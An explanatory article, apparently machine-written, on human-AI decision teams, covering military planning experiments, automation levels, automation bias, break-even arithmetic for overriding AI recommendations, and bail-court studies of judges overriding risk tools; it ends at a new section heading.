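# Human-AI decision teams and rules for overriding AI recommendations

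## What a human-AI decision team is and what counts as an override

In a human-AI decision team, an AI system makes recommendations and a person or staff has the authority to accept, change or reject them. Examples include a judge who sees a computed risk score before setting bail, a radiologist whose software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and a loan officer who may depart from a credit model. Military headquarters are newer to this arrangement. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*. A month later the US Army took COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares plans, to a large exercise in California, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.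 In all such teams, someone has to decide when the person should set aside the AI's output.

In a 2025 US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, for example, planners had to work out how to hit a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. They produced *courses of action*, the military term for plan options that go to a commander for decision. Staff using traditional methods wrote three in about 16 minutes, and AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, like failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

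Suppose a commander receives a plan of this kind, which the software has ranked above the others. The plan depends on a camera that cannot see through cloud. A staff officer tells the commander that a returning pilot has just reported cloud building over the target. The commander must decide whether to accept the software's recommendation or override it.

The top-ranked plan is a *recommendation*, an AI output that proposes a decision or action which a person may accept or reject. Ten unranked plans would not be a recommendation, because choosing one of them would not contradict the AI. The pilot's report is *private information*, a relevant fact that the people have and the AI system lacks. The commander has *final authority*, which means that the commander makes the decision and both the plan and the officer's doubt are advice. An *override* occurs when the commander rejects the plan, reverses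 an earlier approval of it or replaces it with another.

A headquarters could also give the officer a more limited power, a *stop-only override*, which can halt or delay an action but cannot replace it with another. The officer could hold the plan until someone has checked the weather, but could not send a different one forward. This safeguard has little downside where waiting does little harm, but if a rocket is already in the air, halting the defence can lead to deaths.

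An *override rule* sets out in writing who may override a recommendation, on what grounds and by what steps, and what they must record. In the cloudy target example, a rule might let any planner hold a plan for five minutes based on a fact missing from the system's inputs, allow only the commander to replace the plan, and require a one-line log entry giving the fact and its source.

Partial changes are harder to classify. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that an officer in DASH-3, the next experiment in the series, described some of the AI output as about 80% solutions, a foundation to build on. If the staff keeps the strike plan but swaps the camera for a radar, it has overridden the choice of sensor and accepted everything else. An organisation that counts only plans rejected outright will record few overrides and miss most of its staff's corrections.

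### Where the person stands

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that included a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. According to the list, machines have the advantage in speed, force, repetitive work and deductive reasoning, while people are better at perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Taken literally, the list implies automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines might later do, and machine learning has since made the entries on patterns and induction out of date. The list is also little help with overrides, because it assigns each function to either a person or a machine, and an override can arise only when both assess the same decision.

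In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described automation as a scale of ten levels rather than an either-or choice. Low on the scale, the computer suggests one option, which the person need not follow. At level five, it carries out an action if the person approves. At level six, it informs the person in time to stop the action. At level ten, it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

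Most current discussion uses a coarser scheme with three positions, and the strike plan can pass through all of them:

- *In the loop*, the person approves each action. The aircraft do not take off until the commander accepts the plan.
- *On the loop*, the person watches and can intervene. The system sends out the orders, and the commander can call them back.
- *Out of the loop*, the person sets limits beforehand, such as an area, a class of target and a time window, and the system acts within them.

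The Congressional Research Service (2026) matches these positions to the categories in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. In the wording it quotes, an in-the-loop weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. Operators of an on-the-loop weapon can monitor and halt an engagement, which amounts to a stop-only override. An out-of-the-loop weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Human authority then moves to the earlier stages of design and authorization, as *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes for the upper levels of its own five-step scale.

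If the commander does nothing, a strike does not go ahead when the human is in the loop, but it does when the human is on the loop, whether the commander consents or is merely distracted.

These labels depend on how the process is defined. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, and argues that the Defense Department should now drop it. In one of his examples, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a set distance from the car ahead, even though the driver does the same things either way. Neither position guarantees that the person has any real control. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds, and an operator certifies the target,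 but has so little time that a former operator described the job as pressing the button that authorises the weapon to fire.

DiNapoli also borrows a list of nine roles that a person in the loop may play from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. The person may correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, supply reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, carry liability, stand in as proof that somebody acted, slow the process down, keep a job, or connect the system to its users. An override rule matters most for correcting errors and stopping a failing system, because those roles require the power to change the result. Someone who is there only to carry liability is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called the "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that this person absorbs the impact when the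 whole system fails, like the front of a car in a crash.

### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts it or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | False override |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Missed override | Correct override |

The commander makes a *missed override* by approving the camera plan when the cloud is real, and a *false override* by scrapping a sound plan when the pilot was looking at a different valley. A false override can be as deadly as a missed one. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew,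 under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on its own mistaken judgment.

The table assumes that someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. There is a correct answer about an aircraft but not about a course of action, since several different plans may be good enough. DASH-3 tested whether plans were "viable" and tactically valid, meaning roughly that they could work with the fuel and forces available. Henley reports that the best AI tool reached 97% on that test and the human planners 48%. As War on the Rocks points out, the 97% came from a single vendor that had cleaned and normalised the data beforehand, and other tools did less well. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the DASH-2 software was only about as accurate as people, and in one case 70% of its recommendations were valid, though a single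 change to the algorithm would have raised that share above 90%.

When there are more than two options, a correct override can still lead to a bad decision. A DASH-3 commander who rejected a faulty AI plan and picked a staff plan at random would have had about an even chance of getting one that worked. Whether overriding improves results over many decisions depends on how the errors it removes compare with the errors it adds.

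### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers have names for the tendencies that produce missed and false overrides. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and its size varies with the task, interface and accountability. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Only the first error is a missed override, because in the second the system made no recommendation. Better software does not eliminate the bias. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

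*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) credits the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015, and lists causes that include overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust after past machine errors. Human-factors researchers had already described overreliance on automation as misuse, and underuse of it as disuse, in 1997.

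Reducing missed overrides can increase false ones, and vice versa, because many remedies change only how readily a person overrides. In an invented example, an officer receives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and overrides 8 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. That makes 8 false overrides and 10 missed ones. After a briefing on automation bias, the officer overrides 20 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Missed overrides fall to 5, but total errors rise from 18 to 25. Praising the software's track record would push both kinds of error the other way. This pattern will appear whenever a remedy leaves the officer no better at telling bad recommendations from good ones. A live weather feed could reduce both kinds of error because it could help the officer judge which recommendations are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reserves the term "appropriate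 reliance" for this ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues is the closest to a military test. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The researchers conclude that reducing one of these tendencies does not automatically reduce the other.

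The cadets' lower rate of automation bias looks solid. Among trials with wrong advice, the adjusted probability of switching to it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The aversion figures are less reliable, because the study counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so five easy trials for each of 236 cadets would yield about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. The 44% therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the correct advice, so there was no override. Cadets also changed their answers less often in general, which could reflect stubbornness or skill. Their higher practice scores (77% correct against 52%) suggest skill, and so does their switching nearly twice as often when the adviser had a record of extensive testing. The study did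 not isolate the effect of their training, and its task, in which individual cadets judged pictures of aircraft, is quite different from a staff's work on a campaign plan.

### Why the evidence comes from many fields

Experiments like this one are rare, and command staffs publish little about their own overrides. The public accounts of the DASH series include the share of plans that were viable, but not how many AI plans officers rejected or how often the officers were right. Most measured evidence on overriding therefore comes from courts, hospitals, lenders, shops and public offices. At least four differences between these settings and a command post affect how far that evidence applies.

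Teams differ most obviously in how much time they have to decide. A judge can adjourn a bail hearing and a radiologist can order another image. But at the African Lion exercise in 2026, an American officer told reporters that a targeting decision that might once have taken two or three hours took three minutes, with a person still approving the target, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites work in which time pressure increased reliance and work in which it reduced it.

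Fields also differ in how much feedback people get on their overrides. A biopsy or a later scan often shows whether the clinician or the AI was right about a shadow on an image. A judge learns whether a released defendant returned to court, but not how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Military staff never see how a rejected battle plan would have turned out, and an accepted plan may fail for reasons unrelated to the recommendation, so they can override recommendations for years without learning whether their overrides are good.

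The stakes are grave in all three places, but a bail decision or a scan reading mostly concerns one person at a time, and a hospital can study thousands of similar cases. A command decision may put hundreds of lives at risk at once and may have no close precedent, so an average over routine cases is a weak guide to it.

The hardest difference to allow for is that an enemy, unlike a tumour, can study the software that looks for it. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy can feed a headquarters decoy formations and spoofed signals without touching its computers. The enemy can also save the deception for the day it matters most, so a system's past accuracy may overstate its accuracy in battle. The staff's private information can be falsified too. An enemy who learned the override rule could plant the kind of report that obliges an officer to halt a sound plan.

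## The arithmetic of when overriding helps

Three numbers fix the accuracy of a team that makes yes-or-no decisions. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *h* the share of its wrong recommendations that people reject, and *f* the share of its right recommendations that they reject. The team is right when the AI was right and nobody overrode it, or when the AI was wrong and somebody did:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

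The AI alone scores *a*. The difference between the two is (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*, which is the share of correct overrides minus the share of false ones. Overriding therefore beats the AI alone only if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose the AI gets 900 of 1,000 recommendations right. Reviewers who reject 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones make 60 correct overrides and 90 false ones. The team is then right 87% of the time, three percentage points less than the AI alone. These reviewers are six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, but the break-even ratio is nine. If they rejected only 5% of the right recommendations, the ratio would rise to 12 and the team would be right 91.5% of the time.

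By the same test, the officer briefed on automation bias needed a ratio above four, because the AI was right 80% of the time. The briefing cut the officer's ratio from five to three, so the officer's overrides went from helpful to harmful overall.

The break-even ratio rises steeply as the AI improves. At 99% accuracy it is 99, so a staff that catches 60% of the AI's errors will lose accuracy overall if it rejects more than about 0.6% of the right recommendations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive a related ceiling. People who override more than 2(1 − *a*) of all recommendations must do worse than the AI, because there are too few wrong recommendations for correct overrides to match the false ones. The ceiling is 20% of recommendations for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 2% for one that is right 99% of the time. An override log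 alone can therefore be enough to prove that a team is losing accuracy, but a low override rate doesn't establish whether the team is gaining or losing.

Team accuracy on its own can also mislead. In an example that follows from the same paper, an AI is right 70% of the time and two teams using it both score 60%. One team overrides 70 of every 100 recommendations, catching all 30 errors but also rejecting 40 correct answers. The other overrides 10 recommendations, all of them correct. The first team needs to override less, and the second needs to find out why it never catches a mistake. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

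*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and losses caused by following it in the wrong cases. Before the briefing, the officer overrode the AI 18 times, while a perfect judge would have done so 20 times. The officer's override rate was nearly right, so the losses came mainly from choosing the wrong cases to override.

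### Why better software makes the reviewer's job harder

The formula treats *h* as fixed while *a* rises, but *h* may well fall. Suppose an organisation pays checkers according to the accuracy of the final answers. When the AI is wrong one time in ten, careful checking can raise accuracy by up to ten points. When it is wrong one time in a hundred, checking can raise accuracy by one point at most, so the bonus per point has to be about ten times as large to motivate the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that under this kind of pay, the cost of maintaining people's effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers who misjudge how good the AI is will also misjudge how much effort to put in, so a better AI need not produce a better team. Officers do not earn bonuses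 for correct overrides, but their attention is also limited, and they have less reason to give it to software that is nearly always right.

Overriding may still help, because a system's accuracy in tests may not hold in war. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the staff with *h* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.10 lowers accuracy by three points. If decoys cut the AI's accuracy to 60%, the same staff raises the accuracy of the final decisions from 0.60 to 0.78. Its overrides would help on balance if such deception affected more than about one recommendation in seven, or fewer if those were the decisions that mattered most. This assumes that the decoys do not also fool the staff.

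### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every error equally. Let *C_w* be the cost of acting on a wrong recommendation and *C_r* the cost of rejecting a right one. If the chance that the AI is wrong in a given case is *p*, accepting has an expected cost of *p* × *C_w* and overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_r*. Overriding is cheaper when

*p* > *C_r*/(*C_r* + *C_w*)

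If acting on a wrong recommendation does as much harm as rejecting a right one, a commander should override when the chance that the recommendation is wrong is above 50%. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 9%, so the commander should sometimes override a recommendation that is probably correct.

The team can estimate *p* by starting from the AI's record on similar cases and adjusting for what the people know. In an invented example, pilots report cloud before 70% of the camera plans that fail and before 5% of those that work. If 90% of the plans work, then 1,000 plans include 70 failures with a cloud report and 45 successes with one. A report therefore raises the chance of failure from 10% to 61%, and the commander should override even if a failed strike and a cancelled good one are equally bad. If 99% of the plans work, the same report raises the chance of failure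 only from 1% to about 12%. That justifies an override if a failed strike is ten times as bad as a cancelled good one, but not if they are equally bad.

The threshold also depends on what the AI recommends. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses hiring as its example and assigns separate costs to hiring a bad worker and turning away a good one. If the bad hire costs five times as much, a manager should override a "hire" recommendation once the chance that it is wrong passes 17%, but a "don't hire" recommendation only once that chance passes 83%. Similarly, a crew identifying aircraft should need much stronger evidence to reject "civilian" than to reject "hostile", unless missing an attack would be the worse mistake.

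Over many decisions, the break-even ratio becomes *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by *C_r*/*C_w*. At 90% accuracy and a tenfold cost difference, it drops from 9 to 0.9, so the staff who lowered accuracy by three points are now worth having. Per 1,000 recommendations, the AI alone costs 1,000 units (100 errors at ten units each). With the staff, the total is 490 units (40 missed overrides at ten units each and 90 false ones at one unit each). A ratio below one also means that the AI recommends action too readily for what its mistakes cost, since rejecting all 1,000 recommendations would cost only 900 units, less than accepting them all.

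A stop-only override can be worth having even when it lowers measured accuracy, because delaying a correct action often does much less harm than cancelling it. Suppose officers can pause strikes for a check that always shows whether the strike is right. The AI recommends 1,000 strikes, 100 of them wrong, and the officers pause 80 of the wrong ones and 270 of the right ones. If each pause is counted as a rejection, the team's accuracy is 71%, against 90% for the AI alone. But if a wrong strike does 100 units of harm and a pause does one, the total harm falls from 10,000 units to 2,350. An officer should pause a strike when *p*, the probability that it is wrong, exceeds the harm from the delay divided by the harm from a wrong strike, or 1% in this example.

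The advantage of having the power to stop shrinks as delay becomes more harmful, and in this example it disappears once a pause causes a loss of about 23 units. An officer who pauses the defence against an incoming rocket has in effect cancelled it, so the ordinary threshold applies again.

### Where a high ratio comes from

In a yes-or-no decision, a person who overrides the AI whenever they disagree with it is exactly as accurate as they would be alone. To improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are, they must be more likely to override it in disagreements where they are right than in those where they are wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the team's accuracy that treats the errors of person and AI as independent. By this formula, someone who is right 75% of the time, paired with an AI that is right 90% of the time, must be more than three times as likely to override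 the AI when their own answer is right as when it is wrong.

Having information the software lacks is the most dependable way to manage that. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online experiment where 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about made-up applicants. Participants knew which job the applicant wanted, and the software knew the applicant's personality type. Using either fact perfectly, without the other, gave 76% correct decisions. Participants scored 69.5% without advice and 76.2% when they saw the software's best guesses, about the same as the software alone.

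Another version of the software led to better decisions because its designers expected people to override it. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, and participants could see who was applying for an engineering job. The designers therefore ignored engineers and tuned the recommendations to the sales and communications jobs, where participants were unsure. People who used this version deviated from its advice more often (25.6% of the time against 19.7%) and made the correct decision 81.6% of the time. If they had always followed its advice, they could have done no better than by always following the original software's, so the software that is most accurate on its own does not always lead to the best decisions when people can override it. However, participants had a chart showing exactly how job and personality determined who was a good hire, and no headquarters has a comparable guide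 to what it and its software each know.

Child-welfare work provides a less artificial example. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that call workers drew on other information about a family and were more likely to override a risk score when the system had badly miscalculated it. How often people manage this has to be measured, but the arithmetic implies that their advantage can vanish as systems improve. If engineers feed pilots' weather reports to the planning software, *a* rises, but the staff officer then has no information about the cloud that the software lacks.

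People can also help without extra facts if they make different mistakes from the AI. A radiologist who misreads the same faint shadows as the software will approve its errors. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), shared errors limit what any method of combining two answers and their confidence levels can achieve. The person and the AI disagree less often, and when they do, both tend to be unsure, so their confidence levels are little help in choosing between their answers. The limit tightens as the number of possible answers grows. It does not cover discussions in which people and AI reach an answer that neither had at the start.

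### Information overlap and correlation neglect

Agreement between a person and an AI can also mislead. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI's flag merely repeats what the doctor saw on the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who still believes it is 83.1% has counted the same evidence twice. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

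Amin and colleagues build a model around it. Person and AI each draw on a pool of clues, and the *information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If half of what the software knows about a convoy comes from drone images that the staff has also studied, λ is 0.5. The task is to estimate a quantity, such as the convoy's arrival time, and the score is the expected squared error, so lower is better. The model measures the quality of information by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If prior knowledge has precision τ₀, the person's clues τ_H and the AI's clues τ_A, and *T* is the sum of the three, a person who neglects the overlap has an expected error of

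1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The left-hand term is the error the person would have if the sources were independent, and the right-hand term is the extra error from their overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

Comparing the three errors gives four outcomes. In *augmentation*, the person does better with the AI than without it, and in *impairment*, the person does worse. In *automation*, the AI alone does best, and in *complementarity*, the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. The table shows the formulas' results for τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and an overlap of 0.67.

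| AI precision (τ_A) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | Impairment |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | Complementarity |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | Automation, with the person still augmented |

The weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because it adds little new information and the person double-counts the rest. The middling AI adds enough new information to outweigh the double-counting. The strong AI would do better without the person, although the person still benefits from its help.

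Which of these stages occur depends on the overlap. Below 0.5, the AI always helps the person, and the team is best until the AI does better alone. Above an upper limit (0.75 with these values), the team is never best, and the work should pass straight from person to AI once the AI has the better information. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse after seeing the AI's output, so both impairment and automation come from how people use the information. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new evidence from old. They also expect overlap to stay roughly constant as an AI draws more clues from the same pool, and to change when it gains a new kind of source, such as another sensor.

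Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to yes-or-no decisions and add a measure of trust, the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence. They find that distrust can protect someone who double-counts, because it shrinks the part that gets counted twice. But a weak AI may do only modest harm. By their formula, a person who is right 76% of the time drops only to about 75% when working with an AI that is right 65% of the time and has a 90% overlap.

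Their data from ChatBench suggest that double-counting was not the main problem there. In this experiment, online workers answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's answer. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, and workers using it scored 85.1%. Overlap was low (0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for a weaker model), and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored it completely. Workers gave the AI's answer about a quarter of the weight they should have. A simulated rule that weighed the two answers better reached 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. Online workers answering quiz questions often know less than the AI, so these results are weak evidence about staff officers, who may share most of their intelligence feeds with the AI and hold a few crucial facts of their own.

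### Where the arithmetic stops working

With more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer may still not choose the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time on questions where the AI had low confidence. If that rate held for an AI that was right 90% of the time on questions with a single right answer, the break-even ratio would rise from 9 to about 31. Mistaken overrides do less harm with plans, because a staff that discards a good plan may replace it with another good one. A stop-only override avoids the problem because nobody has to produce a replacement on the spot.

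Nobody can say in advance exactly how much harm calling off a sound strike will do, because the target might do nothing or might kill a hundred people the next day. A range is often enough to decide whether to override. If a staff agrees that a wrong strike is between three and thirty times as bad as a cancelled good one, the threshold for overriding lies between 25% and about 3%. A 40% chance that the strike is wrong then calls for an override wherever the threshold falls in that range, and a 1% chance never does. Only the cases in between depend on the exact ratio, and a commander can decide in advance how to treat them.

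Some disagreements are about priorities rather than facts. One plan may put more of the commander's own soldiers at risk, and another more civilians. If the software ranks the first plan higher and the commander chooses the second, the override is neither correct nor false, so *h* and *f* don't apply to it. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this in their hiring model, where a manager's preferences may differ from the company's. They still use the company's costs as the standard, whereas for a military decision someone with the authority has to choose the standard first. The arithmetic can then test the factual claims in each plan, such as whether the aircraft have enough fuel.

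## What happened where people were free to override

The only way to know whether people override well enough to beat the break-even ratio is to measure it. Some of the most detailed studies come from American bail courts. According to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, most places there that use risk tools cannot require judges to follow them, and judges frequently ignore them.

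### Bail judges and a risk algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether to release each defendant before trial. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A scoring tool added up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, then recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges could reject its recommendation for any reason. They overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

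A judge who jails more people may see less misconduct without being any better at spotting risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those expected from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Some of those low-scoring defendants had gone to jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They could do this using judges who released nearly everyone in the same range of scores, because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random.

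The judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The estimate that 10% did better than the algorithm has a standard error of about six points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. An estimated 5% did better than a more sophisticated algorithm.

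The researchers also estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everybody, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. If so, the jailed defendants were on average lower risk than the released ones, though the margin of error is too wide to be sure. Releasing everybody would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free to commit it.

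Even when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, since judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A concern for racial fairness does not explain the result either. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk more equally than it did.

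### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who overrode well and those who overrode badly. The better group contained every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it was broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm. The two groups overrode about equally often and at similar risk scores. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

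The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The two sets of imitated decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates, both slightly higher than the algorithm's. The real judges differed much more, because the better group outperformed its imitation and the worse group underperformed its own. The gap therefore probably came from how the judges handled information the algorithm didn't have.

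Most of this other information was on paper. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually made up their minds beforehand from a report that included details of the charge, the defendant's address and notes from a court officer. The worse judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges when the officer's notes contained warning signs that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to others. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and less to race.

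The worse judges also reacted more to shocking events. After they heard the case of a defendant who had allegedly committed a homicide or another serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Across all the judges, the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among released defendants. A staff that has just lost an aircraft on an AI-generated plan may be tempted to reject the next plan because of that loss, which would be an equally poor reason.

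Better prediction may explain only part of the better judges' advantage. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and nine points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, while the worse judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment kept some people out of trouble, part of the advantage came from setting better conditions rather than from identifying who was dangerous. Similarly, a planner can improve on an AI's strike plan by keeping it and adding a second sensor.

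Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two scores after adjusting for statistical noise. Yet even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to say which individuals beat the algorithm. A commander makes far fewer comparable decisions, so a headquarters could not use this method to identify which commanders are best at overriding from real operations alone.

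### A randomized trial with a different answer

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to test whether a risk tool helped with bail decisions. They analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and not in the other half. In each case the judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the person go without paying a deposit. A decision counted as correct if it gave a signature bond to someone who would commit no new crime under one, or cash bail to someone who would.

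Without seeing the recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not detectably change accuracy. The researchers also calculated that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Llama 3, a large language model given the same facts about each person, was also too harsh.

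Whether the tool was worse than the judge overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a new crime, the judge did better. Below that ratio, including when both mistakes count equally, the results are inconclusive. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. New criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% of cases without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They suggest two reasons for the similar rates. The tool separated high-risk people from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and only about 5% of people seemed to behave differently depending on the type of bail. When the type of bail affects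 so few people's behaviour, even perfect overrides cannot improve outcomes much.

### How both bail findings can hold

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in their mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm, while in Ben-Michael and colleagues' Dane County study the algorithm appeared to do worse than the judge. Much of this conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the algorithm apply its own cutoff, so their result also depends on how strict that cutoff is.

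The same tool could do worse in one comparison and better in the other. Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 people would commit a new crime if released without cash bail.

| Who decides | Given cash bail | Of these, would reoffend | Unnecessary bail | Reoffenders missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 7 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Tool, limited to 20 people | 20 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
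| Tool at its own cutoff | 40 | 13 | 27 | 12 | 39 |

The tool ranks people better than the judge but uses a cutoff that is far too strict. Replacing the judge with the tool would add eight errors, while replacing only the judge's ranking with the tool's would remove four. The remedy here is to move the cutoff. A headquarters could face the same problem with software that ranks targets well but recommends striking too many, and it would do better to fix the cutoff than to rely on officers to reject the excess.

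The tools also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had built its tool from local records and updated it several times, and its predictions were nearly as good as those of a modern machine-learning system. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose scores on a standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Tools this fallible make many errors that overrides could correct. The paper concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that evidence on when judges' overrides help is still limited.

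### Shops that let managers change the stock

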